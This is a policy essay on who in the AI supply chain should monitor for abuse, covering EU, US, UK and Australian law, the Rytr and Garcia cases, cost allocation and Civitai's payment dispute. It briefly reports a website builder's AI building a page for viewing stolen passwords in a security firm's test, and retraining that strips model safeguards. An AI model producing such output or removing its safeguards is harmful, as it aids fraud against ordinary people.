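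The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The article on monitoring after sale wasn't postponed, but it has little effect until the rules for classifying a system as high-risk apply.

The duties to disclose chatbots and mark generated content began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. A vendor can meet these duties without knowing anything about its customers.

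Other EU laws also apply to vendors. A website builder that publishes its customers' pages is a host under the Digital Services Act. It must let people report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it learns of such content and doesn't act promptly. But the Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store, so a daily scan like Lovable's is largely the company's choice. Under privacy law, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective age checks.

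### The ban on nudification tools

The EU's newest prohibition comes closest to requiring ordinary vendors to monitor for abuse. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The prohibition is part of the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the ban has applied only since 2 December.

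A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of an ordinary system that lacks adequate safeguards. An image app that never mentions nudity can therefore break the ban if users can easily undress people with it. A voice tool might also break it if the tool readily produces sexual audio in a real person's voice.

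The law's preamble gives examples of possible safeguards, including content filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a way for people to report material. A vendor could in principle comply without abuse detection if its other measures worked. But the ban itself requires safeguards that correct "observed or reported misuse", so ignoring complaints is risky.

It is unclear how effective the safeguards must be. The binding text requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble also allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If users of an image app made 20,000 attempts a month to create fake nudes and its filter blocked 95% of them, the app would still produce 1,000. The vendor could point to the large reduction, and a regulator could reply that 1,000 a month is not reliable prevention. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8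 January 2027.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, so a business that produces an intimate image by accident does not break it. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is not a deployer and is instead subject to criminal law. The ban applies to AI *systems*, so it plainly binds the vendor of a nudify app, but it is less clear whether it binds a company that supplied only the model.

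Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the rules to cover both "gateway" sites, which direct people to nudify tools, and the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time, and many of the other results were leftover search records. But 22 members appeared on gateway pages, which linked to generation tools beside a politician's biography or portrait. Someone could operate such a page without selling or using an AI system.

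Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities supervise most vendors that rent a model from another company. The Commission's AI Office supervises products whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used its powers under the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudify apps on their services.

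### Software as a defective product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

The directive treats software, including online software, as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A vendor is therefore liable for its whole product, including a model it rented. The model's developer can also be liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the product defective. The victim can claim the full amount from either company. Contracts cannot limit what the companies owe the victim, so an indemnity like the one in Meta's Llama licences affects only which company finally pays.

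A court can also help victims prove their claims by ordering a company to disclose evidence. It must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage.

The directive's main limit is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Money lost to a scammer or a loss of privacy does not count by itself. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue careless companies, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims for lost money or privacy therefore depend mostly on each country's own law.

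### The rise and fall of the Rytr case

The United States has come close to punishing a vendor for what its customers might do. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rytr, a writing assistant, of unfair and deceptive practices. Rytr offered 43 kinds of text, including testimonials and reviews. In one session described in the FTC's *Complaint*, a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr generated a review in which a delighted owner said their dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

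According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had produced over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches, and another over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive shoppers. It also argued that the service was unfair, because the tool had almost no legitimate use and fake reviews harmed shoppers and honest competitors. Rytr settled, and the FTC's final order of December 2024 mainly barred it from providing any tool designed or marketed for writing reviews or testimonials, rather than requiring it to monitor how customers used the tool.

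Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had dissented. Ferguson objected that the complaint did not identify any published review generated by Rytr, according to the National Law Review. A year later, when Ferguson was chairman, the FTC set the order aside with Rytr's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (22 December 2025).

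The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

- The supplier provides the deceptive marketing material itself.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The order concluded that the complaint fitted none of them. Rytr's customers might have used the tool to create deceptive material, but the complaint did not allege that they had published any. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. The new majority rejected the unfairness claim because the complaint had not shown that the tool was likely to cause substantial injury or that the injury outweighed the tool's benefits.

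The original complaint had a gap, but the volumes were more suspicious than the FTC acknowledged in its second decision. One subscriber generated 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month, and they could not all have been honest opinions. Investigators could have looked for those reviews online and asked what Rytr's staff knew about that subscriber. The FTC reversed itself because its majority had changed and the White House had told it to review orders that burdened AI companies, not because of new facts about Rytr.

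Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) reads the decision as an attempt to rule out cases based mainly on speculative misuse by customers. The third situation still leaves room for a case in which misuse is not speculative. For example, if a bank reports a phishing page and the website builder hosting it leaves it online, the builder has good reason to know what its customer is doing.

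### Google as the supplier of a component

The FTC accused only Rytr, so the case did not test whether a model's supplier could be responsible. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* addressed that question, at least at an early stage. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. In October 2024, she filed suit in Florida against the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked.

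Garcia argued that Character.AI was a defective product and that Google was liable as a component maker. Under American law, a component maker can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Google replied that it had not designed or run Character.AI.

In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Judges assume at this stage that the factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether Google had done so.

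In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling, which does not bind other judges. The ruling would also be hard to apply to an ordinary developer. Garcia alleged a close relationship involving former Google staff, Google's technology and its cloud services. OpenAI's link to a toymaker that signs up with a credit card is much weaker, and supplying a sound component to a company that misuses it doesn't usually make the supplier liable.

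### Two American laws written for hosts

Character Technologies' motion to dismiss relied on free speech rather than Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from many lawsuits over what their users post. The law prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, but it does not protect a service that was even partly responsible for creating or developing that information.

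Whether this protects the vendor of a generative tool is unsettled. The vendor's software composed the text or image, which suggests that the vendor helped create it. The vendor can answer that the customer supplied the idea and the software only carried out instructions. Courts have often asked whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. If a customer specifies a bank's logo and an address for stolen passwords, a website builder can argue that the unlawful part came from the customer. That argument is weaker if the tool adds something criminal without being asked, as Lovable did in Guardio's test when it built a page for viewing the stolen passwords.

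The Take It Down Act of 2025 is also poorly suited to generative tools. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required certain platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz and colleagues note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal.

The removal duty applies to services that mainly offer a forum for users' content, or that regularly publish, host or make available non-consensual intimate images. A nudify website with a public gallery seems to fall within it. If a site instead sends each image only to the customer and then deletes it, the FTC could argue that the site "makes available" such images, but the site would have no published copy to remove. If the image appears on a social network, the victim can ask the network to delete it, but this does not shut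 down the tool.

### American proposals to divide the duties

State legislators have tried several ways of dividing duties between AI developers and deployers, the firms closer to users. Colorado's 2024 AI law was an early example, though legislators postponed its start the following year. As passed, it required developers to tell deployers about a system's known risks and harmful uses, and required deployers to assess and manage those risks. The law concerned discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing, so it would have done little about phishing or cloned voices.

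Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion apps to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and has allowed people injured by a violation to sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These duties apply whether the operator rents its model or trained its own.

Another California law covers a vendor's suppliers. If a company provides a service that keeps a deepfake pornography business running, and continues for 30 days after receiving evidence of this, the law presumes it is knowingly helping. This presumption could plausibly apply to a developer that rents a model to a nudify vendor.

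The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal law. Developers would be liable for unsafe design and inadequate warnings. Deployers would take on a developer's liability if they substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it. Courts would then have to decide whether the hidden instructions that turn a general model into a flirtatious companion count as a substantial change.

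Federal policy may also override some state laws. Alston & Bird, a law firm, describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 meant to replace differing state rules with a national AI policy. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so vendors must still follow state laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

### Britain and Australia

Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a generator of fake intimate images, according to PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026). The statute, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers things made or supplied "for use as" such a generator. This wording fits a nudify app better than a general image tool that some customers misuse.

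A company can also be guilty if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their authority, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. The Home Office's guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), dates only from October, so there has been little time for prosecutions.

British regulators have also used privacy and child-protection rules. The Information Commissioner's Office investigated whether Snap had properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI before launching it, and closed the case in 2024 without a fine after Snap improved its assessment. Snap had to answer for the product even though OpenAI supplied the technology. In November 2025 the media regulator, Ofcom, fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudify site, £50,000 for failing to keep children away from pornography, rather than for the fake nudes themselves.

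The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, mainly covers search engines and services where users share content. The law firm Wiggin describes growing concern that some chatbots fall outside the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that the government can now extend the Act's duties to AI services.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has acted against vendors directly, as well as sending disclosure notices to four companion apps. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose nudify services people had used to make images of Australian schoolchildren. The company blocked Australian users that November. Since March 2026, industry codes that eSafety can enforce have also required companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm content away from children.

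### A cloned voice and a lost 20,000

Suppose a scammer clones a man's voice from an online video, calls his retired grandmother, and claims to be under arrest. She transfers 20,000 in her own currency to a stranger's account. The scammer used a vendor's tool that runs on another company's AI model and only asks customers to tick a box about consent. The police never find the scammer.

She must first find out which tool made the voice. Few people record such calls, and a machine-readable mark in the audio is no use to someone listening on a telephone. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, but she needs to know which company to take to court. The table applies only if she has identified the vendor.

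| Place | Possible claim for the lost money | What she would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Fault under national law, against the vendor | The vendor had a duty to protect her, was careless, and would have prevented the fraud with a reasonable check |
| US | Negligence under state law, against the vendor | Similar points, while also overcoming any Section 230 defence |
| UK | Reimbursement from the banks | She was tricked into making a qualifying transfer within the UK |
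| UK | Negligence, against the vendor | The vendor had taken on responsibility for protecting her finances |
| Australia | Negligence, against the vendor | The vendor owed her a duty to prevent a purely financial loss |

In the EU, she could claim under the Product Liability Directive only if the fraud also caused a medically recognised psychological illness. She could then claim for the illness, but would have to persuade a court that a cloning tool without a real consent check is defective. Her claim against the model's developer would be weaker, because the missing check belonged in the vendor's product, not the model.

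Courts in many US states are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, or to hold one person responsible for another's crime. *Garcia* would help her argue that the software is a product, but that case concerned a death. She cannot use the FTC's theory that a supplier must not give others the means to deceive, because only the FTC can sue under the FTC Act.

Her best chance of getting her money back is in Britain, where she doesn't need to prove anything about AI. Since October 2024, banks there have generally had to reimburse people tricked into making such transfers, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in 2025, is aimed first at banks, telephone companies and some digital platforms. A voice-cloning vendor doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories.

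The grandson has a separate claim, because someone used his voice without permission. In the EU he could seek compensation from the vendor under the GDPR if he proved that it had processed his voice unlawfully and that this harmed him. In Tennessee he could sue the supplier of a tool whose primary purpose is to imitate people without authorisation, but a general cloning service would deny that this was its purpose. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let voice actors proceed with some of their state-law claims against Lovo, one of the companies Consumer Reports tested. The actors accused Lovo itself of cloning and selling their voices, and it is easier to hold a vendor liable for that than for a customer's fraud.

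The grandmother's case against the vendor would be much stronger if its records showed that it had flagged the scammer's account and left it open, because that would be evidence that the vendor knew of the danger and could have acted. If the vendor had never looked for abuse, it would have no such record, and she would have to prove that it should have been looking.

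## Who in the chain should carry the duty to monitor?

Present law gives a careless vendor little reason to look for abuse, since a victim could use the vendor's findings against it in court. Reformers disagree about whether the duty to monitor should fall on model developers, on vendors, or on both, divided by contract or statute. Others would rely on app stores, payment companies and hosts to put pressure on vendors.

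### The firm that can prevent the harm most cheaply

One way to compare these proposals is the least-cost-avoider principle from tort law, the branch of law that compensates people for injuries. The principle assigns liability to the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively, even if another party is more to blame. If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm would.

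Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, apply the principle to the whole AI supply chain, from chip makers to end users. They suggest that for deliberate misuse it may point to the end user, who can prevent a fraud by not committing it. But they note that malicious users hide behind anonymous accounts and foreign servers, so the law often can't reach them. The practical question is therefore which company could stop such people most cheaply.

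Scholars disagree about who should carry this duty. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to pick the developer, citing Price and Cohen among others. But Curl and Rozenshtein quote the same two as writing that when medical AI causes harm, neither the developer nor the hospital is "precisely in position to be the cheapest cost avoider".

Jack Solowey takes the opposite view in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*. He argues that a stockbroker using a general AI model can prevent breaches of securities law more easily than the model's developer can, partly because the broker has a compliance team. That is persuasive for brokers, but a two-person company that makes a companion app has no compliance team.

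### An example with invented figures

Suppose one developer supplies 1,000 vendors. The developer can run a monitoring system for 1 million a year, or each vendor can run its own for 20,000 a year, which comes to 20 million. If both approaches caught the same abuse, the developer should do the monitoring, because that would save 19 million a year overall.

In practice they would catch different abuse. Suppose people who misuse these vendors' products cause 60 million of harm a year, made up as follows:

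- 20 million comes from requests that look suspicious to anyone who reads them, such as requests for malware.
- 10 million comes from people who spread their requests over many vendors, which only the developer can notice.
- 30 million comes from requests that look innocent without the vendor's knowledge of the account, the payment or the finished product, such as the request for a bank's login page.

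The table assumes that each firm stops all the abuse it can recognise.

| Who monitors | Cost of monitoring | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 60 million | 60 million |
| Developer only | 1 million | 30 million | 31 million |
| All 1,000 vendors, without the developer | 20 million | 10 million | 30 million |
| Developer and all 1,000 vendors | 21 million | 0 | 21 million |
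| Developer and the 100 riskiest vendors | 3 million | 3 million | 6 million |

Once the developer is monitoring, having every vendor monitor too costs 20 million and prevents 30 million of harm, so it is worth doing. This holds as long as the abuse that only vendors can recognise causes more than 20 million of harm. If it caused just 5 million, the developer should monitor alone.

The last row assumes that 100 website builders, voice tools and similar products account for 27 million of the 30 million. The other 900 vendors, which might sell chatbots for tracking parcels, would have to spend 18 million to prevent the remaining 3 million. A duty limited to the riskiest products is therefore much cheaper than a duty on everyone or on the developer alone.

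The example ignores privacy and the fact that real systems miss abuse and raise false alarms. It also assumes a single developer. With five developers, their monitoring would cost closer to 5 million, and each would notice less of the abuse that people spread over many vendors. Nobody has measured how much real harm comes from abuse that a developer can recognise and how much comes from abuse that only a vendor can, although this affects the answer more than the price of the software does.

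### Developers and the risk of surveillance

Supporters of a duty on developers point out that developers are few, have the most expertise, and can connect one person's activity across many vendors. Williams and colleagues consider developers a sensible place for regulators to start because developers are generally well resourced.

Regulators would also find the duty easier to enforce against developers. Suppose a regulator can inspect 20 firms a year. It could inspect every leading developer annually, but each of the 1,000 vendors in the example would have only a 2% chance of being inspected. A vendor that skipped monitoring would save 20,000, so the fine would have to exceed 1 million for skipping to cost more on average than monitoring. Many small vendors couldn't pay that much. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity.

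A duty on vendors alone might also make developers less careful. Fast Company Middle East compares this to a food safety law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might check less because they expect the restaurants to catch problems. Likewise, vendors might stop checking if the law made monitoring the developer's job.

The main objection is that a few companies would end up watching what people do in thousands of other companies' products. Williams and colleagues warn that duties on developers could encourage widespread surveillance, especially if developers had to store chat logs for long periods to prove compliance. A developer that faced fines for missing abuse but no penalty for reading too much would have a reason to keep more logs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's automated searches reduce this problem by hiding the content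 from staff, but a duty to catch ordinary fraud would require much broader searches.

Developers could also respond by refusing customers. A developer that had to pay for frauds committed through a small voice tool might earn too little from the tool to justify the risk. OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries already gives it considerable power over its distributors, and a broad legal duty would give every developer a justification for demanding similar power over vendors. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that rules become blunter the further they are from the final use, because the same ability that produces phishing emails also produces legitimate marketing.

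### Why GovAI is wary of direct duties

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford examined the narrower question of how the EU and UK should deal with firms that modify another company's model. Their main worry is that such a firm could remove the model's safeguards, for example by retraining it to answer questions about chemical weapons that it previously refused. They cite research finding that this kind of retraining typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

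They exclude firms that use a model without modifying it, but their examples of modification include prompting and scaffolding (writing programs that organise the model's work). A website builder that adds its own instructions and software to a rented model might therefore be included, while a simple chatbot might not.

They compare three options:

| Option | What it could involve | Main advantage | Main disadvantages |
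|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate the downstream firms | Registration, tests of the modified model, incident reports | Regulators can act directly against a firm that makes a dangerous change | Covers a huge number of firms, burdens small ones, and some may know too little about the model to find the risks |
| Regulate the model developers | Vetting customers, monitoring and restricting changes, cutting off violators | Keeps the number of regulated firms small and builds on what developers already do | Regulators can't act directly against the downstream firm, and many of the measures are impractical for open-weight models |
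| Add no new regulation | Clearer tort law or voluntary guidance | Avoids expanding regulation | Gives firms weaker reasons to reduce risks |

The paper recommends combining the options in stages. Governments should publish voluntary guidance for developers and downstream firms. When governments regulate developers, they should also require developers to consider how others might modify their models. Meanwhile, governments should watch for harm caused by modified models and prepare direct duties for a small group of downstream firms in case the other measures fail.

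The paper sketches how that group might be chosen. A firm would be covered only if the original model was already regulated and the firm either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason to believe that its changes created an unacceptable risk. A covered firm would have to register and show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that it had taken effective measures against the risk.

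The paper gives the large number of firms as a reason for caution about going further. Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. Small companies might leave the market if compliance cost too much, or ignore the rules if they thought nobody would check. There might also be too few experts to write and review the detailed safety arguments that regulators would want.

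These practical concerns apply equally to abuse monitoring, but the argument that downstream firms know too little is less relevant. Telling whether retraining has made a model more dangerous requires a good understanding of the model, but a website builder can see from its own records alone that one customer has opened six accounts and published six banks' login pages. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause. Security firms have found thousands of phishing pages on website builders, so the evidence for a direct duty is stronger for website builders than in the cases the paper considered.

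The paper's third option includes tort law. Ramakrishnan defends, with some qualifications, holding developers of large models liable for negligence, which would make them pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. But Ramakrishnan is concerned mainly with serious physical injury, while most victims of phishing lose money.

### Vendors and the burden on small firms

The argument for giving vendors the duty is that they know their customers and can see the finished product. Curl and Rozenshtein consider applications one of the most promising places to regulate, because regulators can observe harm there in a concrete setting. In their view, vendors should be responsible for design flaws and foreseeable failures, but not for sophisticated misuse that they couldn't reasonably have anticipated or prevented. For a website builder, a fake bank page is now plainly foreseeable, but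 a new way of hiding malicious code inside an ordinary-looking image might not be.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar test, which would make each firm liable for the layers of an AI system it controls. A vendor would be responsible for its sign-up process, hidden instructions and published pages. Putting its name on the product would not by itself make it responsible for parts it cannot control, such as the model's original training.

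Small vendors would find a duty to monitor much harder to afford than large ones. A vendor with 3,000 customers who each pay $20 a month earns $720,000 a year, so a $20,000 monitoring system would cost less than 3% of its revenue. A vendor with 100 such customers earns $24,000 a year, and the same system would cost 83% of that.

Exempting small vendors would solve this problem but would draw abusers to them. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that when companies are easy to start, rules that bind only established firms may shift activity to less scrupulous ones. A website builder with 100 paying customers could have thousands of free accounts, and criminals would soon learn that the company didn't have to monitor them.

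It would make more sense to base the duty on what the product does. A law could cover any vendor that publishes customers' websites or clones voices, whatever its size, and exempt a chatbot that only answers questions about parcels. The smallest vendors could start by answering abuse reports, attaching safety identifiers and using a free content filter. These measures would miss a lot of abuse, but they cost far less than a full monitoring system and would give the model developer enough information to help.

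### Shared duties that nobody owns

Many writers want to divide the work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to how much each firm contributes to the risk, knows about it, controls it and can prevent it. The organisation using the AI would still have primary responsibility, but regulators would also look at the firms that supplied it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) says regulators should require companies to pass critical information along the chain. Some legislators have begun to divide liability in a similar way. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), in discrimination cases Colorado's new law on automated decisions splits fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

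Each firm may assume, or later claim, that monitoring was another firm's job. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how AI supply chains can create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every participant can plausibly blame someone else and poor records make failures hard to trace. Lawyers and philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites research suggesting that companies may create this problem deliberately. For example, a company could split its product among several subsidiaries so that none appears to be in charge.

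Dividing duties by role is also difficult because the roles are unclear. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) asks where the developer's role ends and the deployer's begins, and suggests the answer could have billion-dollar implications. A vendor that retrains a rented model, writes its instructions and hosts the results does part of each job.

Lawmakers could avoid part of this argument by assigning specific tasks. They could require a website builder to scan pages before publishing them, send the developer a stable identifier for each user, and remove a confirmed phishing page within an hour. They could require the developer to look for patterns across vendors and warn those affected within a day. If a phishing page stayed online for a week, investigators could then check which firm had not done its task. That would be harder with only a general statement that safety is a "shared responsibility", like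 the one in Anthropic's advice to vendors.

Contracts could assign the same tasks more quickly than a statute, and the parties could adapt the terms to each product. But a large developer usually writes the contract, and Williams and colleagues note that its terms can shift the cost of liability to the other side. Someone who loses money to a phishing page has no part in the negotiation. Contracts are therefore better for settling technical details, such as how vendors send identifiers, than for deciding whether victims receive any protection.

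A stronger approach is joint and several liability, under which a victim can claim the full amount from any responsible firm, as the EU's Product Liability Directive already allows for defective products. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that this may be appropriate for harms that are never acceptable, such as generating child sexual abuse material. No firm could then avoid liability by blaming another, but victims would usually pursue the richest one. For ordinary fraud, this could push developers towards the surveillance and refusals that make a developer duty worrying.

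### When there is no developer in the loop

Open-weight models are a serious problem for any plan that relies on developers to monitor for abuse, because the developers receive none of the requests and cannot withdraw access. Developers can still test an open-weight model before release and explain which changes to it are dangerous.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 vendors in the earlier example switch to open-weight models and take a fifth of each kind of abuse with them. The developer's system would then prevent 24 million of harm instead of 30 million. The real loss would probably be larger, because people the developer had banned would look for vendors it didn't supply. Placing the whole duty on developers would also encourage vendors to switch, since it would give unmonitored models a cost advantage.

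A duty on vendors would apply whether they rent a model or run an open-weight one, which is a considerable advantage over a duty on developers. It would not cover individuals who run an open-weight model at home, because there is no vendor to monitor them either.

Sites that distribute models can do something about that case. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) treats them as intermediaries that must moderate content, much as social networks do. A marketplace can remove a model built to imitate a particular person and ban whoever uploaded it, but it can't see what people do with copies they have already downloaded.

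### App stores, payment companies and Civitai

The remaining proposal is to rely on companies outside the model's supply chain that provide something the vendor needs. Curl and Rozenshtein describe such platforms as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs. App stores can remove a nudify app, as retailers pulled AI toys from sale after PIRG's tests. However, a vendor that operates through a website doesn't need an app store. These platforms also handle so many transactions that even a low error rate affects many innocent people.

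Payment companies have more power because most vendors need to accept cards. Their dispute with Civitai, which hosts other people's image models, is a well-documented example of the effect their pressure can have.

Civitai had about three million registered users in late 2024 and hosted many models that imitate real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 models labelled as depicting a "Celebrity", which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Some of the people depicted were barely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

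Civitai's Bounties feature also let users pay others to make images for them. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025, and identified 323 (about 7%) that asked for images of real people. Some asked for explicit images of those people, which Civitai's rules prohibited. The true number may be higher, because the researchers' software rejected the most explicit pictures, so they had to search those requests by text alone.

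By May 2025, payment companies had pushed Civitai into changing its rules. The site banned content showing incest, self-harm, hypnosis, firearms pointed at people and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped people from earning money from images of real people and made those images harder to find.

These changes did not satisfy Civitai's card processor, which stopped serving the site on 22 May, a day earlier than planned. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai blamed payment firms that consider generative AI sites high-risk, especially if they allow adult content, "even when it's legal and moderated". It promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers instead.

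That month Civitai also banned all models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company attributed this partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, so the payment companies were not the only cause. But they did influence the timing and achieved something that years of criticism had not.

The ban only partly worked. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to save the models before Civitai deleted them, and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had earlier counted 33,804 models of real people on Civitai, so roughly one in seven reappeared there. This suggests the ban made most of them harder to find, although users may have saved the most popular ones first, and nobody can count the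 private copies.

Civitai also continued to allow adult images on its main site, but users had to pay for them by means other than cards. In October 2025 it announced that a separate site, Civitai Green, would accept cards and allow only safe-for-work material (Civitai, 2025).

The pressure also affected material that harmed nobody. The new rules prohibited drawings of fictional characters under hypnosis, which depict no real victim, along with images of self-harm. Tensor.Art, a similar site, temporarily restricted pornographic content in general as well as models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult industry, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses it surveyed had reported being banned by the payment company Stripe. The coalition accused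 Stripe of profiting at the same time from AI platforms that exploited those workers' images.

Payment companies deal with a business as a whole, so they have no good way to single out the customers responsible. On Civitai, one user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, and a fifth of the people who posted bounties made about half of the requests. Requests for deepfakes were even more concentrated. Civitai could see which accounts were responsible and could have acted against them without banning pictures of hypnosis.
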